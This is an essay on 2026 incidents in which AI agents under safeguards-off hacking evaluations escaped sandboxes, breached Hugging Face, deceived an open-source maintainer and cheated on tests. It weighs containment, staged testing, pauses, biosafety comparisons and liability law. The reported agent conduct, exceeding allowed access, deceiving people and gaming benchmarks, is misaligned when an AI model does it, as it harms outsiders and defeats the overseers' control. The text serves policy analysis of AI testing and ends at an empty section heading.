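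AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, early enough for OpenAI to use the results before releasing the model. Other organisations got the warning only when AISI published its findings on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. They still had some time to prepare before open-weight models caught up.

Supporters can illustrate the stakes with a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham said AI had enabled, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. Millions of benefit claimants lost access to many of the department's online services, and some welfare services were still offline a week later. The NCSC also received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

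These figures show that AI-assisted attacks can do great harm, but not that better testing would have prevented any of it. The government had not said who was behind the attack on the department, and nothing published links it to an ability that testers missed. The surge in reports is also recent. In September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued security fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The fourth step of the argument therefore depends on both how bad an attack could be and how likely a test is to reveal something that changes a decision.

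### Reporting results with and without safeguards

A safeguards-off score alone can also mislead, because it leaves out the protections that most users will face. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should report what a model can do without safeguards and how well it refuses dangerous requests with them. The right decision depends on the combination:

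| Ability without safeguards | Refusals with safeguards | What Bowen and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Strong | Release is probably safe, even as an open-weight model |
| No dangerous ability found | Weak | Release may be safe, but later models will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous ability found | Strong | The developer may be able to offer controlled access, but must protect the model from theft |
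| Dangerous ability found | Weak | The developer should not release the model until its safeguards are stronger |

Bowen and colleagues tried this out on four older models, using questions about dangerous chemistry. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, compared with 10–15% for o1. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about as often as o1 but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. o1 would therefore have looked similar to GPT-4o on a test of knowledge alone and similar to Claude on a test of refusals alone. The demonstration used only 39 dangerous requests, and Bowen and colleagues had to estimate the models' knowledge from their public versions.

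The same reasoning applies to hacking. The 91.5% refusal rate OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra measures the model's safeguards, and a model much worse at hacking could have the same rate. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI evaluated both GPT-5.5's hacking ability and its safeguards.

Publishing detailed results could help attackers, so Bowen and colleagues would let developers give the details to a government body in confidence and tell the public only whether a model had crossed a threshold. They also recommend strict limits on who can use an unprotected version of a model, because creating one is a security risk. But they were mainly concerned with people misusing models, and did not consider what an unprotected model might do to outsiders during the test. Their argument is a good reason to test without safeguards, but it does not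 require giving the model access to real systems.

### Whether the incidents were worth learning from

Some testers argue that the incidents were useful findings. AISI describes its agent's attempt to deceive an open-source maintainer as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". AISI had never before seen a model act with this much autonomy and deception in the real world without being specifically prompted to.

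The finding is relevant even though the public cannot use the models in the configurations that AISI tested. Developers run capable agents inside their own companies, sometimes with more access and fewer restrictions than customers have. AISI thinks such agents could cause harm by exceeding their instructions, even if nobody misuses them. A test that reveals this tendency could help developers correct it before they give agents more power.

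Irregular similarly says that the problems its tests uncovered show the need for rigorous testing. But it also maintains that its best-known incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model. If so, the incident mostly exposed weaknesses in Irregular's own set-up, which is a reason to improve the tests but not a benefit of running them.

Accidents are also a poor way to learn, because they aren't designed to answer a question and they put outsiders at risk without their consent. Nobody was watching AISI's July test live, although AISI calls it "a controlled evaluation", and AISI still cannot say how likely the behaviour is in other settings. Testers can also miss the lesson, as OpenAI did with the message board in May.

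Supporters have a good reply to part of this, which is that testers can only simulate dangers they have thought of, while an accident can reveal others. AISI, for example, had not told its agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed the instruction. But once testers know about a behaviour, they can study it safely. Anthropic learned much more from replaying its incidents under controlled conditions than from the incidents themselves, and the replays overturned its first explanation.

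The incidents also led AISI to require a specific reason for giving a test internet access. It is adding live monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution, and is searching its past tests for similar behaviour. These lessons justify studying accidents thoroughly, but not accepting more of them. AISI concedes that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved. Now that testers know agents may deceive real people, they can build simulated people into their tests, and another accident of the same kind would teach them much less.

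Cheating can also make test scores misleading. An opinion article published by CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes the breach of Hugging Face as an attempt to "cheat" on a test. If a model can get the answers without using the skill being tested, as agents could in ExploitGym, its score no longer measures that skill. A developer that trusted the score could overestimate the model's ability at the task.

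Supporters can answer that a test produces more than a score. A tester who reads the record of a run can reject a flag the model did not earn and still learn from how the model got it. The agents that entered Hugging Face's production systems demonstrated a serious hacking ability, even if their ExploitGym scores were invalid. But testers learn this only if they examine the runs closely, and in this case the information came from a break-in that harmed Hugging Face.

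Testers can also design exercises that are harder to cheat on. In Zero Energy, a model had to submit a working credential from the simulated research network. The model had no internet access, so it could not look for that credential on an outsider's systems. This isolation protected outsiders and made the score easier to trust.

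## The case for sealing tests, and for not running some of them

Some critics of the 2026 tests would allow safeguards-off testing only in strong isolation. Others think developers should not test some models at all, or train them further, without first showing that their containment works.

### Testing only in isolation

TAG24 reports that Gang Wang would cut the internet connection entirely because he thinks people underestimate what AI can do. Jessica Ji suggested to Gold that engineers might have to travel to a data centre and plug into its network instead of running risky tests through the cloud. Ji also wants engineers to be able to cut off a model's network access by hand. Andrew Lohn's comparison of test sites to virus laboratories also supports strict isolation, although Lohn wants testing with reduced safeguards to continue. Testers can isolate a model strictly while reducing its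 safeguards, as AISI did with Zero Energy.

The incidents support this position. Every model that reached an outsider did so through a network connection that testers had granted or left open. With no path to the internet, none of them could have reached outsiders, whatever they attempted.

Complete isolation is difficult, however, because a large model usually runs on its developer's servers, outside the sandbox that holds the machines it works on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, these practices allow one outside connection, to the service that runs the model. That connection is narrow, but so was the one to OpenAI's package server. Ji's proposal could remove the need for an outside connection if the model and its targets shared one disconnected site.

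Anthropic also allows tests that need the internet, provided testers can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. A strict rule without this exception would prevent some tests.

### Holding a model back until containment works

Jeffrey Ladish directs Palisade Research, an independent organisation that evaluates models' hacking abilities. He told TAG24 that developers do not know how to prevent escapes completely, and he expects the problem to get harder as models become better at hiding their behaviour. If he is right, even a carefully sealed test may be too risky for some models.

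After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, on the latest models the company planned to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards and the models' behaviour.

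OpenAI also "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the research model that had driven most of the attack, so that researchers could not freely use it. This is the clearest case from 2026 of a developer withdrawing a model because of its behaviour in a test. But OpenAI had never intended to release the model, so it gave up less than it would have by withdrawing a product. The company says it quarantined the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would allow it to resume work later.

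Anthropic paused hacking tests of its unreleased models, along with some of its riskier training. It restarted the tests after adding new safeguards, but kept some training environments closed until staff could review them.

Pausing tests without pausing training could make matters worse, because the developer would end up with a more capable model and know less about it. Training itself can also cause spillovers, and the first warning signs at OpenAI came from training runs. A developer that considers a model too dangerous to test should therefore stop training it and not release it.

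The debate over pausing widened when employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. More than 1,200 people signed it, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

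The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It does not ask for a pause now or mention dangerous-capability tests, so it gives little direct support to stopping any particular test. But it says that society may need more time to develop security measures, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

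Mowshowitz goes further and would make any developer that fails to meet safety requirements pause its most advanced training until it can meet them. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, similarly argues that pacing means allowing "enough time" to reach reasonable safety standards and does not require a fixed delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A condition works better than a date here because nobody knows in advance how long it will take to repair a sandbox. However, someone must decide whether the developer has met the condition. OpenAI set the terms of its own pause and judged when to resume.

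### The comparison with pathogen laboratories

Biologists who experiment on dangerous viruses work under strict rules to prevent leaks, but no equivalent rules cover the escape of AI agents, as Gold pointed out in July. Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, with stricter precautions for more dangerous pathogens. In August 2026 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of US biomedical research, proposed a new biosafety policy. It would require institutions to report every incident at levels 3 and 4, including possible exposures, but a narrower set at level 2, according to a summary by NIH (2026). Institutions would also have to report any loss of containment that could endanger the community.

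US policy on gain-of-function research is a closer precedent for restricting tests. Scientists doing this research alter a pathogen in ways that can make it more infectious or harmful, to predict how it might evolve and to prepare vaccines. Supporters of the research, like supporters of safeguards-off testing, argue that studying a threat early helps the public prepare for it.

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. Officials used the pause to assess the risks and benefits, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). The pause followed safety breaches involving anthrax and avian flu at federal laboratories, as Steenhuysen reported in *U.S. lifts funding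 ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs* (2017). NIH continued to fund some gain-of-function experiments during the pause, its director Francis Collins said in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began reviewing proposals involving "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens" before deciding whether to fund them. These are pathogens that are likely to spread uncontrollably and cause serious illness or death, and that have been made more transmissible or virulent.

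The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the department had put only three proposals through this review since 2017, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. Few proposals may have qualified, but it was also unclear which ones should. The rules covered research "reasonably anticipated" to involve such a pathogen, and GAO recommended that the department develop a standard for applying that phrase. In *High Risk Research* (2026), GAO found that the department still did not consistently disclose how it weighed risks and benefits.

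A stricter policy followed in July 2026. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) sorts experiments by their likely results:

- **Dangerous research** receives no federal funding. It seeks, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes that could seriously harm society, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment.
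- **Potentially dangerous research** can receive funding only after an independent body has reviewed it. The researchers must submit a full assessment of risks and benefits and a plan for keeping the work from becoming dangerous.
- **Research that unexpectedly becomes dangerous** must stop immediately, and the researchers must notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Failure to recognise and report it can make them ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

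The independent body did not yet exist when the government issued the policy. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until agencies had set up the body and published guidance.

The American Society for Microbiology said the ban on "dangerous" gain-of-function research would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, an objection that supporters of realistic AI tests would recognise. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would prefer to invest in safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

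### How far the comparison holds

In both fields, an accident can harm people who had no say in the research. Both also need a rule for work that turns out more dangerous than planned. A duty to stop and report within a day could have ended the ExploitGym run that OpenAI's staff let continue on 27 June, two weeks before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It would also have alerted someone outside the team.

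AI spillovers can be easier to stop than a released virus. Once a virus has infected people outside a laboratory, closing the laboratory doesn't stop it from spreading. In the 2026 incidents, agents acted on outside systems, but the models stayed on computers that the developers or their partners controlled, so shutting down the run stopped the agents. Any malicious software or stolen credentials they had left behind could still do harm.

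Testers would lose this advantage if someone copied a model's weights to a computer outside the testers' control. Copies are a problem even without theft, because a developer may run the same model in training, in tests and in its own offices, and sealing the test site does not contain the other copies. Containment therefore has to cover every place where the model can act, whereas a biosafety level applies to a particular laboratory.

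A more serious difference is that a model with hacking ability can search its sandbox for flaws, including ones its testers do not know about, whereas a virus does not look for weaknesses in a laboratory's air filters. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before agents broke out of it. An unchanged barrier that held against one model may fail against the next.

AI testing also has no agreed equivalent of biosafety levels, though individual companies have begun to make their own. OpenAI, for example, requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools, and requires its strictest security for work with Astra. But another developer could assign a similar model to a different level, or have no levels at all.

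The gain-of-function rules would be a poor template for enforcement because they work mainly through federal funding. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require new legislation. A rule based on research grants would do little to restrain a private AI company that does not depend on them.

### The circularity problem

Biologists can often choose a biosafety level from what they already know about a pathogen. AI testers need to know how capable a new model is to decide how strongly to contain it, but they run the test to find that out.

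Gain-of-function research has a similar problem, since reviewers must judge how dangerous an altered virus will be before anyone has made it. The phrase "reasonably anticipated" was not a clear standard for making that judgment.

The circularity also complicates proposals for pauses. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early one, would use dangerous-capability tests to decide when developers should pause. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 98% agreed that developers should test for dangerous abilities, and 93% agreed that they should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous ones. A rule against testing could therefore remove the evidence that would justify a pause.

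Developers can partly avoid the problem by acting on early evidence. By 7 August, OpenAI had preliminary signs that GPT-6.2 Astra might reach the company's Critical threshold for hacking. It applied its strictest security to work with Astra without waiting for a final rating, and kept many training and testing jobs paused until it could move them to safer environments. This caution looks justified, since OpenAI later rated the model Critical. But gathering the preliminary evidence also carried some risk.

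### Testing in stages

Supporters of testing can reply that developers do not need to measure everything at once. They can begin with a small, tightly contained test and use its results to decide whether to run the next. Anthropic's practices for outside testers suggest a sequence for hacking tests:

1. The model examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses.
2. The model tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, and there is no internet access. Ideally, a second sandbox surrounds the first.
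3. Testers confirm that the hacking tasks have solutions, then run them without internet access while a monitor watches for actions outside the scope.
4. If a test needs the internet, testers first establish whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope.

The outer sandbox matters because a model may do more than its testers expect, even when they have asked it to escape. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic told a model to break out of its sandbox. According to Gold, it succeeded and then emailed an Anthropic researcher, which it was not supposed to be able to do.

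Staging does not entirely remove the circularity, because testers still have to choose the containment for the first stage. They can do this without knowing the model's abilities by starting with the strictest containment they have and relaxing it only as evidence comes in. For many models this will be stricter than necessary. If a model can defeat even the strictest containment, testers have no safe first stage, and the case for holding it back is strongest.

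It is also hard to say when containment has been "shown to work". Suppose a model makes 300 independent attempts to escape and every one fails. By a standard statistical rule, the 95% upper limit on its chance of success is about 3 divided by the number of attempts, or 1% per attempt. A 1% chance would produce about 100 escapes over 10,000 similar attempts. To lower the limit to 0.01%, the testers would need about 30,000 attempts without an escape.

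Even that calculation could be too optimistic, because it assumes that the attempts are independent and that the model tries as hard in the early stage as it will later. OpenAI's agents shared discoveries and built on one another's work, so their attempts were not independent. Anthropic recommends probing the sandbox at length, since a full evaluation can involve thousands of runs, but no number of failed attempts can prove that a model will never find a way out.

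Testers also cannot safely carry clearance over from one model to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Zero Energy, while GPT-6.2 Astra completed it every time. A new model, or one that has had substantial further training, should therefore start again at the first stage.

### If rivals and attackers do not wait

Opponents of pausing argue that others will develop the same abilities anyway. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States cannot pause because China will not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He added that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead in AI. OpenAI expects that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon have abilities comparable to those of the models in its incident.

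Competition also discourages companies from being cautious. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Gold that developers have a strong incentive to skip security controls unless their competitors have them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they cooperated.

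This is a good objection to a long pause by one developer, especially if the pause keeps defenders from learning what attackers will soon be able to do. It is a much weaker objection to sealing a test, because a developer that disconnects its sandbox can keep training its model and measuring most of its abilities. A rival's progress also doesn't protect outsiders from the developer's own careless test.

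Short delays are easier to defend than long ones. OpenAI paused training for two weeks, while AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months. OpenAI kept its largest run on hold for longer, but the comparison suggests that a developer can stop to repair a sandbox without giving up its whole lead. A developer with a close rival would have less time to pause.

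Supporters of longer pauses rely on coordination. Anthropic says the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to pace development together. The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called coordinated pacing probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). But rivals may not comply, and companies can change voluntary promises. In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outran the company's ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

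## The case for making testers pay for the harm they cause

To decide whether a test may use the internet, a regulator has to know what the connection adds to the measurement and how likely the containment is to fail. The tester usually knows more about both. Supporters of liability would therefore let the tester choose the settings and make it pay for any harm to outsiders. Foley Hoag quotes Alex Tabarrok's description of the Hugging Face breach as an externality. Liability is a natural remedy for an externality because a tester that bears the whole loss has as much reason to prevent it as the outsider does.

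The full loss includes more than repairs. Hugging Face had to investigate the intrusion and replace its credentials, and an open-source maintainer had to deal with AISI's agent. California has sued OpenAI over the breach, and its Attorney General's Office argues in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. Even organisations that no agent has interfered with have this further cost.

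### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a tester pays for the harm it causes, no matter how careful it was. US courts apply this rule to activities they consider ultrahazardous, such as blasting with dynamite, where debris may land somewhere unexpected even if the crew does everything right. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that advanced AI belongs in the same category. Developers themselves say that models are getting better at hacking and that safeguards are bound to be imperfect, so some risk to other people's systems remains whatever the developer does.

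Strict liability would also spare judges and juries from deciding what reasonable care means in a field that changes every few months. But Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally identified ultrahazardous activities by the risk of injury or property damage, not financial loss or stolen data. The 2026 spillovers mostly involved data, credentials and staff time. A court might extend the doctrine to cover such harms, or a state legislature could impose strict liability by statute.

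Under negligence law, a tester pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects US courts to apply this rule, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. He thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Under negligence law, an outsider would have to show that the company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is difficult while the norms for AI safety are still forming. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards stronger controls, as it has in computer security.

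In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan prefers negligence in principle, partly because it takes more account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people. This matters for tests whose results help organisations that did not pay for them. But Ramakrishnan would have courts develop the law to compensate economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. When a model does something closely analogous to a crime, Ramakrishnan would also have courts let the case go to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless.

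Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, similarly told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the car's data. Under such a rule, Hugging Face could have put its case to a jury without first finding the mistake in OpenAI's set-up. OpenAI could still have tried to persuade the jury that it had been careful.

### What care a tester owes

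American courts and economists often explain reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, who set it out in 1947 in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Omitting a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. For a precaution that reduces a risk without removing it, the condition is:

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P₀ the chance of the loss without it, P₁ the chance with it, and L the size of the loss.

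In an invented example, a tester could spend $200,000 on live monitoring, which would cut the chance of a $10 million loss to outsiders from 5% to 1%. The monitoring would prevent 4% of $10 million, or $400,000, in expected loss. That is more than the monitoring costs, so the tester would be negligent not to use it. If removing the remaining 1% chance of loss would cost another $150,000, the tester could reasonably decline, because doing so would prevent only $100,000 in expected loss.

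The table compares the expected costs under three rules, assuming that every outsider claims and wins in full.

| Rule | Tester's cost without monitoring | Tester's cost with monitoring | Outsiders' unpaid loss with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Negligence | $500,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Strict liability | $500,000 | $300,000 | $0 |

Negligence and strict liability both make the monitoring worth buying for the tester, but they differ in who bears the remaining 1% risk. Under negligence, a careful tester pays nothing if an accident still happens, and the outsider bears the loss. Under strict liability, the tester pays for that loss, which better fits the principle that testers should pay for the harm they cause.

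In real cases, a court would have to estimate these numbers after the fact, though some cases would still be easy. Checking whether Irregular's test machines were online would have taken so little effort that even a small expected harm would justify it. OpenAI's first escape is harder to judge because it began with a software flaw that nobody knew about. A court would have to ask whether OpenAI should have removed the connection or watched it more closely. OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let the run continue would be harder to defend, because staff had already seen agents using the package server as a route into the wider network.

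Liability also works only as well as the tester's estimate of the risk. Suppose the tester in the example wrongly believes that monitoring would cut the risk from 0.5% to 0.1%. It expects monitoring to save $40,000, so it does not spend the $200,000 that monitoring costs, even though it would have to pay for the whole loss. This worry is realistic, since OpenAI had validated its sandbox before agents escaped, and AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider the risk of internet access.

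*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) reaches a related result in an economic model of when to release an algorithm. Taxes that charge developers for the harm to society do not produce the best outcome if developers and the regulator disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what developers believe. The paper instead proposes that the regulator choose between immediate release and a sandbox trial, then allow or withdraw the algorithm based on the trial's results. Damages differ from a tax because a tester pays them only after harm has occurred, but an overconfident tester will underestimate either one.

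### Whether past incidents make the next one foreseeable

Negligence law generally covers only harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. California argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state cites warning signs in the weeks before the attack and says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents when California sued, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, which notes that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. Of these incidents, only those before July can help show what OpenAI should have expected then.

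In Frazier, Salib and Patja's podcast *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications* (2026), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, reasons from how staff handled the message board in May. He argues that an agent getting around its limits would fail to alarm them only if agents were trying such things all the time. Salib is guessing at what the staff knew, but if he is right, OpenAI could hardly claim that another attempt was a surprise.

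Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), a commentary by a British law firm, predicted two days after OpenAI's disclosure that testers whose models cause harm after July will find it harder to claim they were surprised. AISI's incident began two days after the commentary. Whether AISI should have foreseen it depends on how broadly a court describes the event. By then, any tester could have known that a model might attack an outsider during a hacking test. But the details differed, because OpenAI's models had escaped through an unknown flaw, whereas AISI had given its models internet access and failed to supervise how they used it.

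The complaint also cites an episode on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. An agent in a training run allegedly escaped its sandbox and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in, according to International Business Times UK. If the allegation is true, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the failure to stop the run automatically, even though the reported effect on the outsider was slight.

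NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that California seems to be targeting it alone for a problem all the leading AI developers have found. This reply may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors. But it weakens any claim that the danger was unforeseeable, because a company can plan for a problem the whole industry has identified.

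### Why computer-crime law fits badly

If a person had broken into Hugging Face, prosecutors' obvious choice would have been the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. But no human at OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face's systems, and Foley Hoag thinks negligence may be a better fit.

*AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), suggests a possible way around the problem. One provision of the CFAA covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". A prosecutor could argue that it is reckless to give a capable model hacking tasks, switch off its safeguards and leave it a link to the outside world. Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can also sue under the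 Act.

However, recklessness in this provision relates to the damage, and the access must still be intentional. A prosecutor would therefore have to attribute the agents' intent to the company or persuade a court that setting up the test was enough. Cohen and colleagues cite two cases that might help:

- In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him.
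- In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court allowed a claim that Porsche had intentionally accessed a car's system through a remote software update, although it had not meant to cause damage.

Neither case matches a sandbox escape, because Morris released his program on purpose and Porsche meant its update to reach the car, whereas OpenAI was trying to contain its agents. No court had applied the CFAA to an autonomous AI agent when Cohen and colleagues wrote in August. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directs the US Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally, but it does not change what prosecutors must prove.

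British law has a similar gap. The main offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to secure unauthorised access, and Mishcon de Reya thinks OpenAI probably lacked that intent. Parliament passed the Act long before autonomous agents existed, and it is unclear whether a company commits an offence by carelessly or recklessly releasing a system that then attacks others.

### Lawsuits over the Hugging Face breach

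Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that was not a victim of the breach, filed the first lawsuit over it, suing OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. LASST does not believe any agent has hacked it, according to POLITICO's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). It says the incident harmed it because it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public, as ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports.

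LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law and that this gives the group a claim under the state's unfair competition law. According to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*, LASST, in terms close to Tabarrok's, calls OpenAI's "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" an unfair business practice. Like the federal law, California's anti-hacking law prohibits intentional access, so LASST faces the same difficulty proving intent as a federal prosecutor. OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit".

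Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, cited the breach in a wider lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Uthmeier wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independently approved safeguards, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. This would go well beyond making testers pay, because a court would control how OpenAI develops its models.

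California followed on 16 November with what CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models' cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* describes as the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. The suit alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, meaning harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the nuisance claim involves weighing the potential harm against the social value of unsafe testing. This resembles the Hand formula's comparison of costs and benefits, but on a much larger scale.

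California wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 losses of control, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000. If it instead counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face intrusion, they would owe about $88 million. Neither sum is based on what outsiders lost, so the penalties might deter OpenAI but would not make it pay the true cost of a spillover.

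Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, says in Detrow and Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026) that California's case could have two other benefits. A judge could order better monitoring, and the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial could keep much of that account from becoming public. The Federal Trade Commission has also begun investigating the whole industry, and 15 other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records. No court had ruled on California's claims when it sued.

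### When a developer and an external evaluator share the fault

Anthropic's incidents arose partly because the company and Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access. An outsider cannot tell which of them made the mistake and should not have to find out before recovering its losses. Under joint and several liability, the outsider could collect the full amount from either company and leave them to divide the cost. Porcaro suggests this approach for the company that hosts a model and the one that uses it.

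Joint liability matters most when one company has little money. In another invented example, a developer and an external evaluator are equally to blame for a $10 million loss, but the evaluator can pay only $1 million. If each owes only its own share, the outsider receives $6 million. Under joint liability, the outsider can recover the full $10 million because the developer covers the shortfall. Joint liability would also help an outsider attacked by several developers' models, as happened in the exercise Irregular ran for several customers. Without it, the outsider might have to show which model caused which damage.

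Lior told Axios that leading AI developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, while companies that host or deploy the models may share it if their choices contributed. This seems a sensible starting point for tests, because the developer decides which safeguards to remove and who receives the model, and can usually afford to pay. An evaluator that designs the exercise and runs the machines should still bear some of the cost, or it will have less reason to check the machines' connections.

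The tester and the developer can also agree in advance, by contract, on their shares of the losses. Foley Hoag advises organisations that buy or deploy AI systems to agree on containment, cooperation after an incident and who covers the losses. The same terms would suit testing. But their contract should not limit what an outsider can claim, since the outsider never signed it.

Testers may reply that some victims were careless too. International Business Times UK reports that Hugging Face's investigators found two flaws in the company's own software for processing datasets. Many US states reduce an award if the victim was partly at fault. Some reduction gives outsiders a reason to maintain basic security, but a large one would leave people who never agreed to take part in a test with much of the cost.

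### Outsiders who do not sue

Liability has no effect if nobody makes a claim, and some outsiders never notice an intrusion. Others notice an attack but don't know who was responsible, as was the case with Hugging Face at first. Salib pointed out in September that AI companies had no duty to disclose such incidents, so outsiders depended largely on testers to come forward.

Courts could partly correct for this by increasing the award in the cases that reach them. If only one victim in three sues, tripling the damages makes the tester's expected payment equal to the expected loss. But a court would not know what proportion of victims sue, and US courts usually reserve punitive damages for conduct worse than ordinary carelessness.

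Even a victim with strong evidence and a known attacker might not sue, as the case of Hugging Face shows. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said on 31 July that the company was "a tiny startup with like 200 people" and had neither the legal resources nor the will to sue OpenAI (Novak, 2026, *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*). Delangue preferred to collaborate. He asked OpenAI to commit $100 million of computing power to help the Hugging Face community build cyber defences, and said their conversations had been good. In September the chip maker Nvidia announced it would buy Hugging Face. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told POLITICO that these developments had convinced him "somebody" needed to sue.

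A private agreement can compensate a victim faster than a trial. But the payment depends on bargaining power and the companies' wish to keep working together, so it may be well above or below the loss. A volunteer who maintains open-source software has far less bargaining power than Hugging Face. Lawsuits by states partly address this problem because a state can sue when victims cannot, but a government that decides which tests were reasonable is again making judgments that liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

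### Losses larger than the tester can pay

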